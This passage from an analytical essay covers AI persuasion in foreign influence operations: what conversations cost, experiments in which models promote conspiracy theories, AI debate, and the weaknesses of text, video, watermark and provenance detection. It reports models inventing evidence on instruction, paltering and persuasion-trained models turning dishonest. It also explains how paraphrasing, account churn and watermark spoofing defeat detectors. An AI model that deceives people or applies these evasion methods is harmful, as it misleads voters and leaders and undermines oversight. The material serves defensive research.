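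A foreign state that wants to change a vote could respond by holding its conversations in the last days before the vote, when every domestic campaign is also competing for attention, or by returning repeatedly to the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, so the value of a long campaign, such as an attempt to wear down support for an alliance over several years, is unknown.

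The fading of persuasive effects over time protects leaders less. A minister who has to decide tonight whether to close a border will act before a false impression fades.

### The price of one conversation

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. If an English word is six characters including the space, a 294-word reply is about 440 tokens, and the six replies in a typical conversation total about 2,650.

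The operator also pays for the model's input, which for each reply includes its instructions and the whole conversation so far. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and each message from the other person is 40, the input totals about 13,500 tokens over six replies.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the experiments, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Reading costs about 6.7 cents and writing about 6.6 cents, so the whole conversation costs about 13 cents. The table gives the same calculation for other models, adjusted because newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. The newest Claude model's price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and the prices for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, are the off-peak ones on its *Models & Pricing* page in early September 2026.

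| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 28 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | 13 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 / $1.98 | 1.4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.22 / $0.66 | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.3 cents |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only Opus 4.6 of these five models, so they did not measure how persuasive the cheapest ones are. A model that reasons at length before each reply would also cost more.

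The canvassers earned £140 an hour. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, or $42 at $1.30 to the pound, not counting any time spent waiting for a partner. That is more than 300 times the price of the same conversation with Opus 4.6. Since the canvassers were also about half as persuasive as AI, each point of persuasion cost roughly 600 times as much.

The canvassers' high pay exaggerates the cost gap between people and AI. Random laypeople earned £12 an hour, or about $3.60 per conversation. That is still 27 times the AI's price, and they had about a third of its effect. A state could hire cheaper writers, but they would have to accept about 57 cents an hour to match the AI's price of 13 cents for 14 minutes of work.

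### Getting strangers to talk

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. For a 14-minute conversation, the participant's time therefore cost about $3.60, while the AI cost 13 cents. Attention was by far the larger expense, even with a ready supply of volunteers.

Most earlier research on AI persuasion leaves out the cost of getting a message in front of voters. Chen and colleagues (2025) included this cost and estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. In one of their experiments, a chatbot conversation persuaded about one person in eight. At 13 cents per conversation, the model's fees would come to about $1 for each person persuaded. Nearly all the remaining cost would come from finding voters and getting them to talk. They also judge that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand, since a campaign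 can always buy more advertising but can't easily find more people willing to talk to a chatbot.

A covert foreign operation must also pay for accounts that look real and pass a platform's checks, and replace the ones the platform closes. Suppose an account costs $1 and survives long enough to send 500 opening messages, and one stranger in a hundred replies and stays for a full conversation. Each account then yields five conversations, so accounts cost 20 cents per conversation, which is more than it costs to generate the conversation with Opus 4.6. If only one stranger in a thousand stays, accounts cost $2 per conversation.

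If a conversation costs an attacker 13 cents in model fees and $2 in accounts, doubling the model's price raises the total by 6%, while doubling the price of an account raises it by 94%. Identity checks and quick removal of fake accounts therefore look like a better investment for a democracy than making AI text expensive. They also work against attackers who use open-weight models, which can be run without paying any developer.

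Repeated conversations also take more of the listener's time. Talking with a million voters once a month for a year would cost about $1.6 million in fees for Opus 4.6, which many governments could afford, but each voter would have to spend nearly three hours. Few people would give a stranger that much time for free, and paying them at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid would cost about $44 million.

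AI may also make it cheaper to reach people. Senator Mark Warner says that AI tools can help foreign states identify which audiences to target (Drozdiak 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). DiMolfetta (2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*) reports that AI gives foreign operatives cheaper ways to spread deceptive messages as well as produce them. Chatbots are also becoming a normal part of domestic politics (Bayar 2026, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*), and a voter who is used to messages from a campaign's chatbot may find one from a foreign impostor less odd.

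Whoever controls a chatbot that people already use can reach them most cheaply. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that a malicious actor who gained control of such a system could exploit people's reliance on it to persuade them on a mass scale. Because users start the conversations themselves, a state with influence over a popular chatbot would not need fake accounts or opening messages.

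For everyone else, limited attention remains a serious obstacle. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about elections. The experiments do little to weaken that argument, because they measure effects on people who are already listening.

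The price of tokens hardly matters when the target is a leader. An attacker who wants to influence one defense minister can spend $100,000 on a false identity, an introduction and months of correspondence. The minister is protected instead by the difficulty of getting past the staff.

The experiments differ from an attack by a foreign state in other ways too. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and people who would never join one may react differently. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but they had no particular reason to suspect the persuader. A voter who suspects a foreign government might resist much harder. Suspecting that the writer is a machine seems to matter less. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

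Each person also heard only one side of a domestic policy question, so the 13 points measure the effect of an unopposed argument. In a real dispute over a treaty, the government, the newspapers and the voter's own family might all argue the opposite, some with their own AI.

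## Whether truth has an advantage when AI argues both sides

If both sides of a dispute use equally good AI persuaders, their efforts might cancel out, or the side with the truth might win. Truth has an advantage if the same persuader moves people further toward true beliefs than toward false ones. Economists have shown that competition between persuaders can reveal the truth when nobody can fake the evidence and everyone gets a hearing. In experiments with a single AI that is free to lie, people who are unsure what to believe move about as far toward falsehood as toward truth. They do better when the AI has to be accurate, or when a second AI argues the opposite.

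### When rivals bring out the truth

Suppose a parliament is deciding whether to stay in an arms treaty with a neighboring country. It thinks there is a 70% chance the neighbor is complying, and it will stay in unless cheating looks more likely than not. Two foreign governments know the truth, and neither can forge evidence. One supports the treaty and, if the neighbor is complying, has inspection records that prove it. The other opposes the treaty and, if the neighbor is cheating, has photographs that prove it.

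The treaty's supporter publishes the records if the neighbor is complying, and the opponent publishes the photographs if it is cheating. Parliament learns the truth either way, although neither government cares about informing it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows more generally that the audience in such a contest learns all the facts if, whatever they are, some persuader wants them known.

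Competition matters most when the audience is naive. Suppose the neighbor is cheating, and only the treaty's supporter, who keeps quiet about it, can reach parliament. A wary parliament would notice that it had seen no inspection records and guess why, but a trusting one would still think compliance 70% likely and stay in the treaty. Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated one, but it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are here.

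The result no longer holds if the governments can forge evidence. Suppose both can, and half of all forgeries pass inspection. When a forgery fails, parliament knows which government is lying. When one passes, the records and the photographs both look convincing, so parliament learns nothing from them and stays in the treaty. The neighbor is cheating in 30% of cases, and the forged records pass in half of those, so parliament stays in by mistake 15% of the time. If a tenth of forgeries pass, the error rate is 3%. If all of them pass, it is 30%, the same as if neither government had spoken.

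Forgery does more harm when parliament hears only one side. If only the treaty's opponent can reach it, a trusting parliament leaves the treaty by mistake in 35% of cases. A wary parliament knows the photographs may be fake, so after seeing them it puts the chance of cheating at only 46% and stays in. It stays in even when the photographs are real, so the possibility of forgery prevents genuine evidence from changing its decision.

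Competition can also suppress genuine information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies whose drugs each work well for 20% of patients. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug suits them, or reveal nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing.

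The outcome changes if each company can test the other's drug, because each would want to publish its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competing persuaders are certain to reveal at least as much as colluding ones only if each persuader could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. States often fail this condition. For example, a government may hold the only records of its missile tests, just as a company may be the only one able to test its drug. Satellites and inspectors help because they let rival states expose each other.

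Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no persuader can drown out the others with useless messages, though doing so is a standard tactic in influence operations. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when falsifying information is costly, one persuader's openness can encourage openness in others. Generative AI makes falsification cheaper, which may weaken that effect. When disclosing the facts costs money instead, persuaders can leave disclosure to one another, and adding another persuader can make the audience worse off.

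### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI can invent evidence and no opponent rebuts it. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a conversation where people typically sent four or five messages. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to make things up.

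The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. Neither experiment had a control group, but earlier experiments with this method found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

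People did not seem to notice that the misleading AI was worse, and few people can check a dozen claims during a five-minute chat. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments stronger and more informative than the truthful AI's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it.

Truth did have an advantage in producing big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI persuaded many people that a theory might be true, while the truthful one persuaded fewer people but more completely. Small shifts may be enough for a state that wants to spread doubt about an election, but a state that wants someone to take a risk because of a lie probably needs a large one.

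The researchers then told everyone who had talked with the misleading AI that it might have used false information, and had them talk with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The defense neutralized the whole attack, if the test is whether beliefs returned to their original level.

The correction had advantages that a government answering a foreign campaign usually lacks. It came immediately and reached everyone who had heard the lies. The second AI, another copy of GPT-4o, had the full conversation and the first AI's secret instructions, which showed exactly what to rebut. Even so, the correction left people less skeptical than the truth alone did. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those who heard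 the lies and then the correction.

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. The most successful misleading AI raised the share posting in favor by only 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory affected posting about three times as much as arguing for one.

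Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with claims they might have to defend in public. If so, a false story that depends on ordinary people to share it will spread less than expected from its effect on private belief. This protection is limited because a foreign operation can spread the story through fake accounts, and a voter can act on a private belief without mentioning it to anyone.

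### Who is easiest to mislead

Costello and colleagues studied only people who were unsure, but confidence matters a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. An AI then discussed some of the questions with them and argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

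When people were only 50% confident in their own answer, the AI persuaded them about equally often whether it argued for the truth (83%) or a falsehood (82%). At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. Confident people were much harder to persuade if they were right, but only slightly harder if they were wrong. These estimates come from pooling four experiments after the fact, but they fit the results on conspiracy theories well.

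An attacker should therefore prefer topics that people know little about, many of which are in foreign affairs. Most voters know whether prices have risen at their local shop, but not whether a distant army has crossed a border. Truth may also have had a better chance against the conspiracy theories than it would in a new crisis, because AI systems have been trained on years of rebuttals of well-known theories, and no such rebuttals exist for a story that appeared this morning.

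Leaders' specialist staff have more relevant knowledge, but a source with a good record can still mislead them. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some people learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right. In the last conversation, the AI argued for a false answer to a question that the person had answered correctly and confidently. It succeeded in 67% of cases if it had been right every time before, and in 21% if it had been wrong every time. A foreign operator could give accurate information for months and lie only when it matters most.

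Without feedback, people did not learn which AI to distrust. The AI that had always been wrong succeeded in 48% of cases and the one that had always been right in 38%, a gap that may be due to chance. Intelligence services can check their sources' claims against later events, which voters seldom do, but many claims about a foreign leader's intentions are never clearly confirmed or refuted.

AI may also have weakened the advantage that truth has when people argue. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, human persuaders won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. AI persuaders won 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood. AI's lead over people was 13 percentage points for truths and 30 for falsehoods, but the difference between those leads could be due to chance.

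An earlier experiment found the same pattern. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for steering them toward either correct or wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human persuaders by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for correct answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was correct and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap overstates the advantage of truth, because some people already knew the answer.

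Older AI systems sometimes gave up defending a false position. Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine, and an AI assigned to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, AI persuaders abandoned a false position 8% of the time and a true one only once in 1,467 conversations. But GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

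Models' own beliefs may give truth some advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending views they already held. But the judges were also AI systems and the questions were matters of opinion, so the result provides little evidence about whether human audiences would end up with more accurate beliefs.

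### Requiring the AI to be truthful

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed most of its ability to increase belief in conspiracy theories. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9 in the second experiment, while arguing against one lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 5.9% of the claims made in favor of the theories as false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction.

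Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory. It would start presenting accurate information and end up arguing against the theory. But even when the AI did argue for the theory, the instruction reduced its effect to 64% of the ordinary GPT-4o's.

The remaining effect shows that an AI can palter, or mislead people without lying. For example, a foreign news service could accurately report that a neighboring country has called up 20,000 reservists, closed an airfield to civilians and moved fuel toward the border. It would mislead readers by leaving out that the country does the same every autumn, for an exercise it announces months ahead.

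A fact-checker who checks the report one claim at a time will mark every claim as true and miss the deception, which lies in what the claims imply together. To catch it, the fact-checker has to ask what else a reader would need to know. Costello and colleagues found that even without the accuracy instruction, the most truthful quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

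Paltering is also hard to define precisely enough to police. Jones and colleagues had two people label the tactics in a sample of conversations, and the two agreed least about which statements were misleading. AI persuaders in those experiments nearly always combined misleading statements with outright false ones, but nobody was checking their claims. An attacker who expects fact-checkers has good reason to palter instead of lie.

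Some developers' models are harder to misuse than others'. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
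| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, so belief fell. The other three models mostly complied. When they argued against a theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive when promoting them, so truth had no consistent advantage across the three. When promoting the theories, Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude but raised belief less, which suggests that making more false claims does not make an AI more persuasive.

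GPT-5.2 is evidence that a developer can build a capable model that rarely helps people spread conspiracy theories. This does little to stop a hostile state, which can write its own instructions for a more compliant commercial model or an open-weight one with the safeguards removed. Honest models mainly protect the people who use them. A voter who asks an honest chatbot about a rumor will probably get an accurate answer, even if a dishonest one generated the rumor.

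It may also be hard to keep AI honest when it competes to persuade. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that training models to win over audiences led to misaligned behavior even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. A democracy that tuned its AI to win arguments with foreign propagandists could make that AI less honest.

### Hearing both sides

An opponent can supply the facts that a persuader misleadingly leaves out, which is how competition brings out the truth in Milgrom and Roberts's theory. Several recent experiments have tested whether people judge better after hearing two AIs argue. Most of this research is about how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the setup closely resembles a contest between rival persuaders.

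In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans with mainstream or skeptical views of COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI.

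The single AI failed to help even though truth had an advantage. When it argued for the right answer, 75% of the people who had been wrong switched, compared with 51% of the people who had been right when it argued for the wrong answer. This advantage is larger than in most of the other experiments, perhaps because the AI had to argue from real scientific sources. But more people started out right than wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

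Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of conversations with a single AI. Skeptics improved after both, and their larger improvement after debate may be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain on little-known topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve after people heard a single AI. Even 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing between two answers. People who felt at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so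 their confidence was somewhat informative.

Majority voting worked better still. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% in small groups whose members each read the debate and then voted, and discussion among the members did not raise it further. AI judges benefited less reliably from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An official who gave a weak AI both sides' arguments and asked for a verdict might do worse than one who asked it the question directly.

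A skilled speaker can still sway a fair debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. Neither side could invent facts, but in most debates one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon or faulty logic. This style moved verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. An honest defender would have to do without this advantage, though it may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge.

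Hearing from both an honest AI and a dishonest one is also less useful if people can't tell which is which. For *RogueAI* (2026), Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues built an online game in which players question two AI suspects, one of which is allowed to deceive them. In 415 completed games, players identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The deceiver tended to give shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on these signs was right 75.6% of the time. An attacker who knew the rule could easily write longer answers to evade it.

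People who consult several chatbots may get some of the benefits of a debate without staging one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a person advised by several AI systems with different agendas can do about as well as with a perfectly loyal adviser, if some weighted mix of those agendas matches the person's interests. For example, a doctor might consult AI systems from rival drug companies. Each favors its own company's products, so the biases offset one another. The biases would not offset one another if every popular chatbot in a country came from the same foreign power.

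The debate experiments favor truth more than most real contests do. Both sides had equally capable AI and equal space, and the researchers paid people to follow the whole exchange. A foreign operation can look for voters who will never see a reply, or reach voters before anyone has written one. Leaders are in a better position than voters because they can order staff to present the strongest opposing case before any major decision. This works only if the staff have time to prepare and access to evidence that the attacker has not corrupted.

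## Whether detection can keep pace with generation

Debate helps people judge a message they have already seen. If defenders could detect hostile messages automatically, platforms could remove or label them before most people saw them.

Defenders have four main methods. Classifiers detect traces that AI leaves in text, pictures and sound. Watermarks are hidden signals that an AI system builds into its output. Provenance records document where a file came from. Network analysis identifies accounts that act together. Classifiers have done badly in recent tests on realistic video, and watermarks and provenance records work only if whoever made the content cooperates. A campaign is easier to spot than a single post because network analysis has more evidence to work with.

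### The problem of false alarms

Suppose a platform receives one million political posts in a week, and a hostile state produced 1% of them. A detector catches 95% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 hostile posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 legitimate ones, so only 16% of the posts it flags are hostile.

A platform that removed every post the detector flagged would delete about five legitimate posts for each hostile one. People could review the flagged posts instead, but at a minute per post that would take about 980 hours. The detector would still help, because one in six posts they read would be hostile, compared with one in a hundred if they read posts at random.

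| Hostile share of posts | Hostile posts caught | Legitimate posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few hostile posts. Researchers therefore often report the share of fakes a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

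### Text classifiers and their limit

A text classifier scores how likely it is that AI wrote a passage. Some classifiers are neural networks trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others use the probabilities a language model assigns to text. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered versions, as it usually does for text it generated.

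Rewording the text weakens both kinds of detector. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had software repeatedly paraphrase AI-written passages of about 300 tokens. The AUROC of detectors that use a model's probabilities fell from 96.5% to 25.2%, which is worse than guessing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of passages caught by a neural network from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%. Both the detectors and the models that wrote the text are long out of date, but *TeleTwin* (2026) still describes text detectors as having limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages.

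Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on every detector, including future ones. The limit depends on the total variation distance between AI and human text, written here as δ, which is the largest gap, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that an AI passage belongs to the set and the chance that a human passage does. The distance is 0 if AI writes exactly as people do and 1 if no text could come from both.

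The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most δ. It follows that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

The total variation distance δ between AI and human writing ranges from 0, when their distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If δ is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 87.5% (guessing scores 50%), and at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches at most 51% of AI texts. If δ is 0.1, the limits are 59.5% and 11%. As AI writing approaches human writing, even the best possible detector does little better than guessing.

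The formula does not determine how large δ is. Sadasivan and colleagues give some evidence that δ shrinks as models improve, and they point out that an attacker could train a model to imitate a specific group of people.

### Why a campaign is easier to spot than a post

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit is too pessimistic when a defender has many texts from the same source, such as a suspicious social media account, because small differences between human and AI writing add up over many posts.

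Suppose an AI system uses a certain sentence pattern in 55% of its posts and people use it in 45% of theirs. A defender who judges a single post by this pattern will be right 55% of the time. A defender who counts the pattern in 100 posts from the same account will be right about 84% of the time, and with 400 posts, about 98%.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

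(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

If AI writing becomes twice as close to human writing, a defender needs about four times as many posts to detect it. Detection becomes impossible only if the two are identical, which Chakraborty and colleagues consider unlikely because people write in so many different ways. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer samples still helped.

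The same reasoning changes the result of the false-alarm example. Suppose the million posts come from 20,000 accounts with 50 posts each, and 200 of those accounts are hostile. If the detector's errors are independent, it will flag 47 or 48 posts from a typical hostile account and two or three from a typical honest one. A platform that investigated every account with at least 25 flags would find practically all the hostile accounts and investigate almost no honest ones.

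In reality the errors are not independent. A detector might flag every post by a non-native speaker who writes stiff, formal English, and checking more of that person's posts would only make the platform more confident in its mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a defender needs more texts when the texts depend on one another, as an account's posts on a single topic do.

An attacker can respond by abandoning each account before it has posted much, but this is expensive. In the earlier example of $1 accounts, abandoning each one after 50 messages instead of 500 would raise the cost per conversation from 20 cents to $2.

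Detection methods that rely on many samples are of little use to leaders, because a head of government who receives one forged letter can't get more from the same forger.

### Fake images, recordings and video

Classifiers for images, sound and video look for traces such as odd pixel statistics or unnatural motion between frames. They often fail on a new generator because its traces differ from those in their training data. They also fail when a platform compresses a file, because compression erases faint traces.

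Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier standard test, is a collection of fakes that people had shared on social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Defenders then made progress on this test when Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned a simple open-source detector to reach 81% accuracy, close to the best commercial tool's 82%. However, catching up on a fixed set of fakes is easier than keeping up with new ones.

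*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, most of them fake, from real political incidents. The most accurate commercial tool, Reality Defender, judged 93.5% of the images correctly. Its errors work out to 11 missed fakes and four false alarms. But only 32 of the images were genuine, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%.

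Video was much harder. Calling every clip fake would have been right 82% of the time, and none of the three commercial tools that accepted video was that accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a respectable AUROC of 85% on the videos but an accuracy of only 69%, because its threshold for calling a clip fake was badly set. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) found the same weakness in some of the 36 image detectors it compared. A user could correct this by adjusting the threshold, but would need recent examples already known to be real or fake.

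Detectors also become outdated quickly. Three of the detectors that Lin and colleagues tested came out of a DARPA program, and each missed more than 80% of the fake images.

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 use newer generators and focus on footage that matters in a crisis. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events and had nine AI systems generate continuations. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUROCs of 68% to 99% on older public tests. On these videos, their averages for the different generators ranged from 44% to 57%. When the researchers simulated how videos change as people share them, the proportion of fakes caught by a group of specially trained AI models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

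*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos after simulated reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector caught 14.1% of the fakes. If 1% of a million videos were fake, it would catch 1,410 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine videos. Before any reposting, the same detector had an AUROC of 93% on a separate test. After five rounds of compression, it performed close to chance.

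These results probably understate what the best-equipped defenders can do. Liu and colleagues tested only detectors with publicly available code, and both teams simulated the sharing. A commercial tool updated every month might do better.

People can't make up the difference by looking more closely. In the same study, 225 volunteers judged 22 clips and were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. AI specialists did no better than undergraduates. Human reviewers and software also tend to miss the same videos. Liang and colleagues collected 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers had judged to be real, and the seven conventional detectors averaged an AUROC of 47.5% on them.

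A government has some advantages over a newsroom or a voter in detecting fakes. Its analysts can check a video against other records and ask for the original file, which no platform has compressed. Live calls are harder to check because phone lines also compress sound, and an official has to respond while the caller is talking.

### Watermarks

Defenders can look for a watermark, which is a signal the AI developer deliberately added to the model's output. In a common design for text, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list at each step, and the model chooses green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone who has the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

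Suppose half of all tokens are green in ordinary writing. If 130 of the 200 tokens in a passage are green, the passage almost certainly carries the watermark, because fewer than one ordinary passage in 50,000 would contain that many. A 30-token post with 20 green tokens has about the same proportion, but about 5% of ordinary posts of that length would have at least that many. Watermarks are therefore much easier to detect in essays than in short posts.

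Rewording damages a watermark as it damages other traces. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked passages their detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also showed that an attacker can learn enough about the hidden pattern to write text that the detector attributes to AI. A state could use this to cast doubt on a rival's genuine statement.

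A bigger weakness is that an attacker can use a model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that watermarking can prevent misuse only if every major model has it. The operators behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns described earlier already preferred freely available models, and a state that runs its own copy has no reason to add a watermark. A watermark can show that a text came from a particular developer's model, but a text without one may still have come from a model.

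Watermarked text is becoming common because of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The rule took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems, and providers of older ones had until December 2. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic has said that future Claude models will watermark their text, and other developers that signed the EU's code of practice will add their own marks. Anthropic's mark can't be traced to a person or a conversation, so it would not help an investigator find who is running a campaign.

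Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, says that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, but the replies that made AI so persuasive in conversation are well above it, at nearly 300 words each.

### Provenance records

A provenance record can show that a file is genuine. The leading standard, from an industry coalition called C2PA, attaches a signed history to a file. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if the file is later changed, it will no longer match the signed code.

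As Deshmukh and colleagues point out, provenance records and watermarks depend on voluntary adoption and do nothing about the enormous amount of unmarked content already online. Taking a screenshot of a file also removes its provenance record. Even a valid record can't show that a caption is accurate, so a real photograph from an old war can still mislead people about a new one.

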